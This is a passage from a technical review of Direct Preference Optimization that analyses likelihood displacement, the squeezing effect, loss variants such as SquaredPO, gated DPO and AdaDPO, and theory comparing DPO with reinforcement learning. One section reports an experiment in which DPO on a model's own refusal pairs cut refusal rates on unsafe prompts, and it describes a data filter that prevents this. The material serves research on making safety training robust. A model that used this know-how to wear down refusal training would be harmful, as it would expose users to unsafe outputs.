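The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it replaces a set of coefficients, which are mostly positive in practice, with 1.

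To test the score, the researchers trained models on subsets of 512 pairs, chosen from five points across a data set's range of scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and with the lowest scores it rose. When the researchers chose the subsets by edit distance instead, the probability rose in almost all of them. The raw score depends on length because hidden embeddings of different responses mostly point in similar directions, so a long dispreferred response raises the score by adding more terms.

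### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues also tested a simpler case, with a single prompt to which the model gives a one-word answer indicating agreement or disagreement with a statement. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten runs, and some of the tokens whose probability rose.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
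|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", and "Yes" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

In the first row, the probability went to other ways of writing the same answer, so the fall did no harm. In the other rows, some of it went to the opposite answer. Similar falls occurred with IPO and in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning, so displacement requires neither unbounded margins nor supervised fine-tuning.

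The model computes a token's logit, its score before conversion into a probability, by multiplying the token's fixed-length vector by the hidden embedding. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding along the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. Suppose, as a toy example, that each vector is a single number measuring agreement, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +1, so training moves the embedding towards agreement. A move of 1 would change the probability of "Never" from 0.05 to 0.01, "No" from 0.85 to 0.53 and "Yes" from 0.10 to 0.46. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has gained far more.

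In longer responses, the lost probability can also flow to whatever the model already considers most likely. Once two responses diverge, each position in the dispreferred response has its own context, in which the loss only pushes a token down. The table shows one such step, of size 1, applied directly to the logits of four possible tokens:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 |
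| B | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| D, the dispreferred token | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The step raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so A gains the most, and B and C lose probability even though the loss did not target them. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. *MaPPO* (2025) describes it as DPO lowering the probability of every response except the most likely one.

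Their broader framework predicts how a training step in one context x affects the log-probabilities in another context x′. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the formula, with η as the step size:

change in log π(·|x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the training context. K measures how strongly the model's parameters link the two contexts, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. If K is large, lowering the probability of a sentence in one context also lowers the probability of similar sentences elsewhere. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the framework first to supervised fine-tuning and then to DPO.

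### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can undo safety training. They generated two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model decided between two responses of the same type. Each model then trained with DPO on its own pairs, with more refusals as the only goal. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell instead:

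| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Both models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training on such pairs is like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". It lowers the probability of one refusal, and some of that probability shifts to compliant responses.

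As a remedy, the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when they kept more, the rates dropped again. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses, as Pal and colleagues had proposed, also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less than the filter did.

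The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals, and either kind alone was enough to lower the refusal rates. For this task, a developer could probably get much of the benefit by always pairing a refusal with a non-refusal. The score should be more useful where responses don't fall into such clear categories, but it is also harder to tell there whether displacement has done damage.

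### When a fall is harmless

A drop in one response's probability matters little if the probability moves to equally good responses. Most prompts have many acceptable answers, and the one in the data set may not be among the best. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless for that task.

Some decline is even to be expected if the reference model was itself fine-tuned on the preferred responses. Suppose those responses have the same distribution as the reference model's own samples. Their average log-ratio is then

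E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −KL( π_ref(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ), with y sampled from π_ref

which is zero if the policy has not changed and negative otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues made this argument in 2024, and MaPPO reports their conclusion as a proof that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of preferred responses. That is too strong. A fine-tuned model does not necessarily reproduce the distribution of its training responses, and in the CHES experiments preferred responses did rise in the subsets with low scores. The log-probability of the preferred response is therefore a useful warning sign, but samples from the policy are needed to judge whether its fall is harmful.

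### Losses that resist displacement

Several remedies from 2026 change the loss instead of the data. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, start from the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence belongs to a family of penalties of the form

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(t), where t = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

with f(t) = t log t. Following DPO's derivation with a different f gives the loss

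−log σ( β f′(t_w) − β f′(t_l) )

The derivation works only if f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero, assuming the limit exists. This condition ensures that the best policy gives every response nonzero probability. Earlier work also required f to be convex, but Pipano and colleagues show that this is unnecessary.

They also prove that the same loss follows from an objective that penalises changes only to responses in the data. If some response outside the data scores at least as high as those in it, the best policy under this second objective gives each response in the data at most c times its reference probability, where c is the value that minimises f. For the KL divergence, c is 1/e, so even the preferred response loses at least 63% of its reference probability.

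Their loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. This removes the forced fall, but it sets no lower limit on the preferred response's probability. The margin becomes

β ( log(t_w)/t_w − log(t_l)/t_l )

The margin is 0.30 for policy A, almost the same as in DPO. For policy B it is about 63,000, so the loss is practically zero and training would not restore the preferred response. Any protection must therefore come earlier in training. If the log-probability of the dispreferred response falls by 3 while that of the preferred response does not change, the margin is 6, compared with 0.3 in DPO, and the pair has almost no further effect. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four passes through the data. They report less displacement than with DPO, more resistance to over-optimisation and competitive results on standard benchmarks.

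Another approach is to weaken the push against the dispreferred response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already considers unlikely but that still produce a large, noisy gradient. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the log-ratio of the dispreferred response by a gate g between 0 and 1:

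margin = β ( log t_w − g log t_l ), where g = σ( α(s − τ) )

In one version, s is the geometric mean of the dispreferred response's token probabilities, with α = 50 and τ = 0.10. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.20, 0.5 when s is 0.10 and 0.02 when s is 0.02. The gate counts as a constant in the gradient computation.

With a gate below 1, the loss no longer depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. At g = 0.5, policy A has a margin of 0.25 and a loss of 0.58, while policy B has a margin of −0.25 and a loss of 0.83. The smaller margin also keeps the gradient weight high, so the gradient keeps pushing up the probability of the preferred response.

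Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The figures are changes in log-probability relative to the model before preference training, and the margin is the value before multiplying by β.

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
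| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO achieved a much larger margin than the other three methods, but it reduced the probability of preferred and unrelated responses far more. IPO's finite target removed most of the fall in preferred responses. Cal-DPO, which pulls implicit rewards towards fixed values, was almost as good as the gate on preferred responses, so fixing the level of the rewards may be enough. An extended supervised stage before DPO, which Ren and Sutherland proposed as a remedy, did not help, and preferred responses still fell by 12.2. The gate also improved the probability of preferred responses in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters.

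ACPO similarly scales down the dispreferred response's reward, but only once the margin reaches a target that grows with the length of the two responses. Huang and colleagues tested it on vision-language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The preferred responses' rewards stopped falling, and the models generally outperformed those trained with other methods on tests for invented visual details.

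*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ComPO, a method that, unlike the CHES filter, is meant to learn from pairs with similar responses. ComPO makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each one raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the dispreferred one's, and combines these yes-or-no results into an update. It thus targets both probabilities directly, and leaves the clearer pairs to ordinary DPO. The paper reports higher length-adjusted win rates and changes in probability consistent with less displacement.

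### Gradient imbalance

*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different complaint, that DPO suppresses bad responses more strongly than it promotes good ones. In the paper's example, the preferred response has probability 0.10 and the dispreferred one 0.02. The derivative of the loss with respect to a probability P equals the derivative with respect to log P, divided by P. The derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities have the same size, so the derivative with respect to the dispreferred response's probability is five times as large as the one for the preferred response.

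This imbalance appears only in the gradients with respect to probabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that the gradients with respect to log-probabilities are balanced. It also doesn't measure how fast the probabilities change, because training adjusts parameters rather than adjusting probabilities directly. If the preferred response's log-probability rises by 0.01 and the dispreferred one's falls by 0.01, their probabilities change by about 0.001 and 0.0002. The preferred response's probability then changes five times as much, the opposite of what the derivatives seem to suggest.

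AdaDPO replaces β for the preferred response with

β_w = β × P_w / P_l

or with a similar ratio that includes the reference probabilities, and treats the ratio as a constant in the gradient. Whole responses can give extreme ratios, such as 148 for policy A, so the main experiments adjust for length and cap the ratio at 2. In practice the method therefore gives the preferred response at most twice the usual push.

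That could reduce displacement even if the original diagnosis is unhelpful. In the two-parameter example above, doubling the preferred response's coefficient changes its movement from 1 − 2 = −1 to 2 − 2 = 0. The researchers treat displacement as a separate problem and leave this possibility to future work.

The comparison of AdaDPO with DPO trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 16 combinations of learning rate and β for each method. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judges responses to 805 prompts, the best AdaDPO run had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.3%, against 46.4% for the best DPO run. AdaDPO scored higher than DPO in 13 of the 16 combinations, but in only 9 without the length adjustment. DPO did slightly better on the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, 42.9% to 41.5%, a difference within the margin of error. This is reasonable evidence that AdaDPO slightly improves length-adjusted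 scores, but it doesn't show that balancing the derivatives is the cause.

### Wrong rankings

A low loss also leaves open which of the two responses the policy is more likely to generate. In their 2024 study of preference rankings, Chen and colleagues calculated how low the loss must go before the policy favours the preferred response. Let c be the reference model's lead for the dispreferred response:

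c = log( π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) )

The policy ranks the pair correctly only when its gap in log-probability has moved by at least c, so the margin must be at least βc and the loss at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1:

| Reference model's lead for the dispreferred response | Loss needed to correct the ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.598 |
| 12 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

The loss on every pair starts at 0.693. How far it must fall to correct the ranking depends on c, the amount by which the reference model's log-probability for the dispreferred output exceeds that for the preferred one. A modest reduction is enough when c is 2, but when c is 50 the loss must fall almost to zero. Differences of that size are common between long responses.

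Chen and colleagues trained three models on Anthropic's dialogue data. For Pythia-2.8B, fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly had switched to the correct order when validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mainly because margins grew on pairs that were already in the correct order. This helps explain why the two DPO-trained models mentioned earlier ranked only 42% of pairs correctly. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, both trained with reinforcement learning, each scored 40%, so low ranking accuracy is not unique to DPO.

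Correct rankings don't guarantee better responses. Early in DPO training, Pythia-2.8B's ranking accuracy rose along with its win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Later the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margin too far damages abilities the model learned in pretraining.

### The conditional equivalence argument

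Yang and colleagues build a broader argument on these wrong rankings. If Δr is the difference between the true rewards of the two responses, the best policy satisfies

log( π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) ) = log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) + Δr/β

As the section on DPO showed, this policy can still favour the dispreferred response. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same objective only if no pair in the data has this problem.

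That conclusion does not follow. Yang and colleagues concede in their appendices that the substitution behind DPO holds regardless of the ranking, and that the optimum of reinforcement learning has the same wrong ranking. Their remaining argument is that DPO always favours a larger gap between the responses, while reinforcement learning stops at the gap in the formula.

Their proof supports this by widening the gap slightly beyond the reinforcement learning optimum and showing that the DPO loss falls. But it includes only labels that favour y_w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 26.9% of labels favour y_l when Δr = 1. If the margin rises from 1 to 2, the loss on labels for y_w falls from 0.313 to 0.127, but the average loss over all labels rises from 0.582 to 0.665. With labels in the true proportions, the DPO loss is lowest at the reinforcement learning optimum, even if that optimum leaves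 the pair in the wrong order.

The proof's construction would also lower the one-sided loss for pairs that the best policy ranks correctly, where the methods agree according to the theorem. The difference shown in the proof comes from treating preferences as certain, which leads to unbounded margins for any reference model.

Estimates of how often the optimum keeps a wrong ranking differ widely. Yang and colleagues put the figure at 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, while Chen and colleagues' figure of about 99% accuracy under perfect optimisation implies about 1%. Both use the same formula, but with different models, data and estimates of preference strength. In Yang and colleagues' data, Δr/β averages only 0.20, so Δr averages 0.02, which would mean that judges choose the preferred response about 50.5% of the time. That seems too weak a preference for pairs selected by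 a reward model, and the reward model's scores may not be on the Bradley–Terry scale. But even at 90% agreement, Δr/β would be only 22, less than half the standard deviation of the reference model's log-ratios (46.69), so many wrong rankings would probably remain.

Their claim about vanishing gradients, which concerns the speed of training rather than its objective, is better supported. DPO's gradient weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, however badly the reference model ranks it. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the dispreferred response minus its log-probability for the preferred one. When the policy assigns the two responses equal probability, the weight has dropped to σ(−βc). With β = 0.1, this is 0.23 if c is 12, which still allows progress, but 0.007 if c is 50. Progress on badly ranked pairs can therefore become very slow before their order changes, which is consistent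 with the few switches that Chen and colleagues observed.

To keep the gradient strong, Yang and colleagues subtract an offset from the margin:

γ ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) )

Taken literally, this is enormous for whole responses. It is about 4 × 10^18 for the worked pair at the start of this section, with their setting of γ = 0.25. The gradient weight would then be 1 for every pair throughout training, as in the unlikelihood baseline that produced repetitive text. The experiments therefore presumably rescale the probabilities.

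In those experiments, the method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO. The gap was much larger when the researchers first fine-tuned the reference model on dispreferred responses, with CPO scoring 24.3% to 27.6% and DPO 15.5% to 17.2%. This shows that CPO is less sensitive to a poor starting model, though such fine-tuning damages more than the ranking of pairs.

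Another comparison casts doubt on wrong rankings as the main explanation. The researchers tried DPO with the reference model's log-ratio clipped at zero, so that pairs it ranked wrongly counted as ties. A margin above zero then requires the policy to favour the preferred response. Under a newer judge, the clipped version reached 23.9% and CPO reached 34.0%. Most of CPO's advantage over this baseline must come from something other than removing negative targets, perhaps from pushing harder on every pair.

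## How the objective differs from reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

DPO and reinforcement learning are both meant to find a policy that maximises the true reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model. Whether they reach the same policy depends on the data and on what the models can represent. Theoretical work since 2024 has mostly studied what happens when the data are incomplete or the models are too limited.

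### The two objectives and their gradients

Let r̂(y) be the implicit reward β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). For one prompt, reinforcement learning has the objective

maximise E[ r(y) − r̂(y) ], with y sampled from the policy

and DPO has the objective

minimise E[ −log σ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) ) ], with the pair taken from the data set

In reinforcement learning, r̂ is the penalty subtracted from the score. In DPO it is the score.

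| | Reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in the average | New samples from the current policy | Stored pairs |
| Signal | A number from the reward model | Which response won |
| Penalty for leaving the reference model | Applies to every sampled response | Acts only through the log-ratios of stored responses |

The gradients look more alike than the objectives. The policy gradient allows any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response, so one can subtract the adjusted score of a second sample y′. Let Δr be the true reward of y minus that of y′, and Δr̂ the same difference in implicit reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use this step to put both updates in the same form:

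reinforcement learning: ½ E[ (Δr − Δr̂) ( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) ) ], with y and y′ from the policy

DPO: β E[ (σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂)) ( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) ) ], with y and y′ from the data

The DPO formula assumes that each pair has many labels, split in the proportions given by the Bradley–Terry model. With a single label, σ(Δr) becomes 1 for the winner, which gives the gradient shown in the section on DPO.

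Both updates adjust the difference in implicit reward between two responses, Δr̂, until it equals the difference in true reward, but they use different measures of the remaining error. At the start of training Δr̂ is 0, so a true difference of 1 gives an error of 1 in reinforcement learning and 0.23 in DPO. A true difference of 10 gives errors of 10 and 0.50. Reinforcement learning therefore puts much more weight than DPO on large differences in reward.

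For small errors, σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂) is close to σ′(Δr̂)(Δr − Δr̂), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. A sampling scheme called PILAF cancels that slope by sampling pairs from the current policy and choosing each pair with extra weight 1/σ′(Δr̂). The slope is 0.25 at a difference of 0 and 0.045 at a difference of 3, so a pair with a difference of 3 needs about 5.5 times the weight of a pair with a difference of 0. With this sampling, the DPO gradient approximates the reinforcement learning gradient, but Shi and colleagues prove that the approximation gets worse as rewards grow. In their experiments with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2-large, reinforcement learning had a clear advantage when they multiplied the reward by 4.

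The binary cross-entropy loss can be used without a fixed data set. Online DPO applies it to new pairs of outputs sampled from the current policy and labelled during training, often by a reward model.

### When the two methods share an optimum

DPO and reinforcement learning have the same best policy if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons connect every possible response, the data are unlimited, the policy can represent the solution, and the reference model gives every response some probability.

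To prove this, number the responses to one prompt and let n_ij be the share of comparisons between responses i and j. If response i wins a fraction f_ij of them, the average loss is

Σ n_ij [ −f_ij log σ(r̂_i − r̂_j) − (1 − f_ij) log σ(r̂_j − r̂_i) ]

Each term is lowest when the predicted probability equals f_ij. Under the Bradley–Terry model, f_ij = σ(r_i − r_j), so the loss on a pair is lowest when r̂_i − r̂_j = r_i − r_j. The best policy for reinforcement learning, π*, has implicit reward r − β log Z, so it satisfies this equation for every pair and minimises the total loss.

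Any other minimiser must also satisfy the equation for every pair in the data. If a chain of comparisons links responses i and k, adding the equations along the chain gives r̂_i − r̂_k = r_i − r_k. When chains link all responses, r̂ equals r plus a single constant c, and

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) + c)/β )

The probabilities sum to 1 for only one value of c, so the policy is π*.

Yang and colleagues proposed the extra condition that π* rank every pair as people do, but the proof does not require it. The proof also holds regardless of how often each pair appears, as long as the comparisons stay connected. But no data set can link 10^470 responses by direct comparison, so in practice any link to responses outside the data must come from the parameters that responses share.

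### Responses outside the data

Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0. The data contain many comparisons of the first two responses but none that include the third.

| | Reference model | Best policy for the true reward | Another minimiser of the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.082 |
| Second response | 0.3 | 0.161 | 0.018 |
| Third response | 0.2 | 0.108 | 0.9 |
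| Average DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| Average reward minus KL penalty | 0.50 | 0.62 | −1.07 |

Cross-entropy only requires the first response to be 4.53 times as likely as the second. Both policies satisfy this, but the one in the last column is far worse than the untrained model. To restrain the probabilities themselves as well as their ratio, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* adds a supervised loss on the data used to train the reference model.

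The table overstates how well reinforcement learning would do, because the calculation uses the true reward of the third response, and a reward model trained on these comparisons would have no data about that response. If the model scored the third response 3 points above the second, the best policy would be (0.239, 0.053, 0.708). A 4.3-point lead would produce the policy in the last column. The penalty limits the effect of a wrong score on the policy but cannot correct the score.

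The loss also allows many policies that training would probably not reach. If the policy has a separate logit for each response, a gradient step on the first two responses does not change the third logit. Training from the reference model then ends at (0.683, 0.151, 0.166), which is fairly close to the best policy. In a language model, the logits share parameters, so the same step can raise or lower the third logit.

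Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use a more extreme example. The reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for these two, the DPO loss is

log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever b, the probability of the dispreferred response, is 0, so the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises it. PPO gives (1, 0, 0) because the KL penalty is infinite for the third response, which the reference model never produces. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

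The policies that reinforcement learning can return are a subset of those that minimise the DPO loss, because the best policy for any well-fitted reward model also minimises that loss. The example showing that the subset is proper depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax over tokens doesn't produce. If every response has a nonzero reference probability and the reward model can output any score, the implicit reward of any DPO minimiser can serve as the reward model, and reinforcement learning would then return the same policy. The practical difference therefore depends on the scores reward models give to unfamiliar responses.

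Xu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks, eight prompts and eight responses, using data that covered only some pairs. Both the DPO policy and the reward model overrated some responses outside the data, and DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such responses unlikely, which they attribute to the penalty on its samples. They also found that PPO beat DPO on larger benchmarks.

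### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) generalized the argument in *The Importance of Online Data*. They objected that earlier counterexamples used preferences without exceptions and allowed arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. In their version, the policy can fail even when the implicit reward is almost exactly right on the responses that the reference model produces. If the implicit reward is too low by e on all of those responses, their probabilities are exp(−e/β) times what they should be, and the remaining probability goes to other responses. With e = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the remainder is 9.5% of the total probability. If it goes to a response with zero probability under the reference model, the KL divergence is infinite.

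For reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. The trained policy is at least as good as the reference model by those scores, so

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r]

and the KL divergence can be at most 2R/β. This leads to two different requirements for coverage, which they measure by how many times more likely a policy can make a response than the reference model does. DPO needs a limit C on this ratio for every possible policy. Reinforcement learning needs one only for policies within the KL bound. In both cases, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C times the root-mean-square error of the learned reward.

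The guarantee for reinforcement learning can be weak. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the bound on the KL divergence is 100, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that even a bounded divergence allows an exponentially large ratio. The guarantee also assumes bounded rewards. They defend this assumption on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, while nothing similar limits the implicit reward.

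HyPO adds the KL penalty to DPO to test whether the penalty explains the difference in practice. It applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and the penalty to new samples from the policy, which need no labels. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
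| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Sampling from the policy thus helped even without new judgments. But HyPO had lower win rates than PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that reward models may also generalise better.

A data set can provide coverage without containing the best response. In another of the paper's examples, each response has two features, (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and its score is a weighted sum of them, so the second score is always halfway between the other two. If comparisons show that the second response beats the first by 4.5 points, the third must beat the second by another 4.5. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the first response the best.) A policy that starts with equal probabilities and uses β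 = 1 would then give the third response 99%, although no comparison included it. In this case, it is correct for both responses in the data to become less likely.

In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, DPO and reinforcement learning both found the best response even though it was not in the data. In a second simulation, where the responses had no features in common, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses with no evidence about their quality.

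### Forward and reverse KL

The derivation of DPO showed that the reinforcement learning objective equals −β KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant, where π is the policy being trained and π* is the best policy. This divergence, called the reverse KL, averages over the trained policy's own responses. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that DPO instead minimises the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), which averages over the best policy's responses.

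Both divergences are zero when π = π*, so the distinction matters only if the policy cannot represent π*. Suppose π* gives three responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and the model can represent only these two policies:

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| A: (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| B: (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) | 0.42 | 0.90 |

The forward KL is lower for B, which covers both good responses but produces the bad one 40% of the time. The reverse KL is lower for A, which produces the bad response only 5% of the time but leaves out one of the good ones almost entirely. Ji and colleagues prefer A's behaviour for generating text, although it gives less variety.

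In DPO, cross-entropy exactly minimises the forward KL between the judges' choice probabilities and the model's for the pairs in the data. If β = 1 and the responses come from the reference model, this objective approaches the forward KL between whole policies as the number of responses in each choice grows. For ordinary pairs, describing DPO as minimising the forward KL between policies is an analogy, and it does not cover responses missing from the data.

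Ji and colleagues also propose EXO, a method that reverses the divergence without reinforcement learning. It samples several responses from the reference model, turns their log-ratios into one distribution over that small set and their rewards into another, and minimises the reverse KL between the two. They report better results than with DPO and PPO. The direction of the divergence therefore doesn't depend on whether training uses stored or new responses.

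### Limited models

As the section on DPO explained, a policy with too few parameters cannot match every difference in reward, and how closely it matches each one depends on how often that pair is compared. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. DPO made the policy worse when most comparisons were between the first and third responses. If most comparisons are between the first and second, θ becomes negative and the policy improves.

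Each response in this example starts with a probability of one third, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely. Song and colleagues' coverage condition therefore holds, yet DPO fails. The two results are compatible because their guarantee also requires a small error in the implicit reward, which this policy can't achieve.

Reinforcement learning with the true reward cannot fail in this way. The reference model is one of the available policies and incurs no penalty, so the chosen policy's average reward must be at least as high as the reference model's. This holds however limited the policy is, but requires an accurate reward model.

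Shi and colleagues work out which method has the better optimum with unlimited data, depending on which model is too limited:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent π* | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot represent π* | Reinforcement learning at least as good | Either can be better |

In the last case, the two methods are equal if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express exactly the same rewards.

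One of their examples uses the same one-parameter policy, with three responses whose rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Comparisons of the first and third responses pull θ up, and comparisons of the second and third pull it down by the same amount. If all pairs are equally common, DPO stays at θ = 0 and produces the worst response a third of the time. With β = 0.1, the best θ for reinforcement learning is about 10 (or −10, by symmetry), which produces the worst response less than 0.01% of the time and raises the average reward minus the penalty from 0.67 to 0.89. Online DPO doesn't close the gap in this setting, even with the PILAF scheme. Gopalan and colleagues call the example degenerate because it is symmetric. In their own example, DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction rather than leaving it unchanged.

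Shi and colleagues tested these predictions by restricting GPT-2-large. Reinforcement learning did better than DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and used an accurate reward model, but DPO did better when they left the policy unrestricted and trained only the reward model's last layers. The DPO runs were online, so they don't test training on stored pairs.

They also argue that a policy has a harder target than a reward model of the same size. A reward model gives one score to a finished response. A policy must choose each token according to how good its possible continuations are. For a token that does not end the response, the required value is

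q(token) = β log E[ exp( q(next token)/β ) ], with the next token sampled from the reference model

and for the last token it is the reward itself. Even if the reward is simple, these values mix it with the reference model's habits.

Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can need more data than a separate reward model in a task with two-token responses. If the reward depends on only k of d features, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log(d)/n with n preference pairs, but DPO's cannot shrink faster than d/n. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, k log(d) is about 345, compared with 1,000 for d. The faster rate requires an estimator that favors sparse solutions, which ordinary cross-entropy training does not do explicitly, and the proof doesn't directly cover longer responses. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, separate reward models were more accurate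 than DPO's implicit rewards when data were scarce.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to each response's implicit reward. δ can account only for parts of the reward that do not affect the reinforcement learning solution. In their three-response example, δ must therefore be the same for the first two responses. The difference between the implicit rewards of those two responses is then 2βθ, which must equal the true difference of −1. With β = 10, θ is −0.05, as in reinforcement learning. The frequency of each pair no longer affects the result, as long as comparisons link all three responses.

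They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference data set and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions across many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The theory may not explain AuxDPO's gain. It assumes far more possible responses than parameters, which leaves many allowed values of δ, but the training data contain far fewer responses than the model has parameters. Enforcing the constraint exactly would therefore usually force every δ to zero. The implementation uses a penalty instead, which lets δ absorb part of the preference signal.

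### Why a reward model might help

Limits on what the models can represent can explain why one method beats the other, but developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why the two-stage method should help in that case. A reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond its training data, and samples from the policy add none. The researchers prove that if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, both methods have the same solutions under ideal optimisation, whatever the size or coverage of the data set. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy can represent the solution.

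Their experiments found a difference anyway. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, comparing offline DPO with a two-stage online version. Both used the DPO loss with the same settings, so PPO could not be the cause. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher.

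Both methods used the same number of gradient steps. Applying the online procedure to a model already trained with offline DPO improved it further, without new human labels. The online version also did better on a measure that combined the likelihood of the data with the KL penalty, so its advantage is unlikely to come from a quirk of the judge.

Swamy and colleagues then examined several possible explanations:

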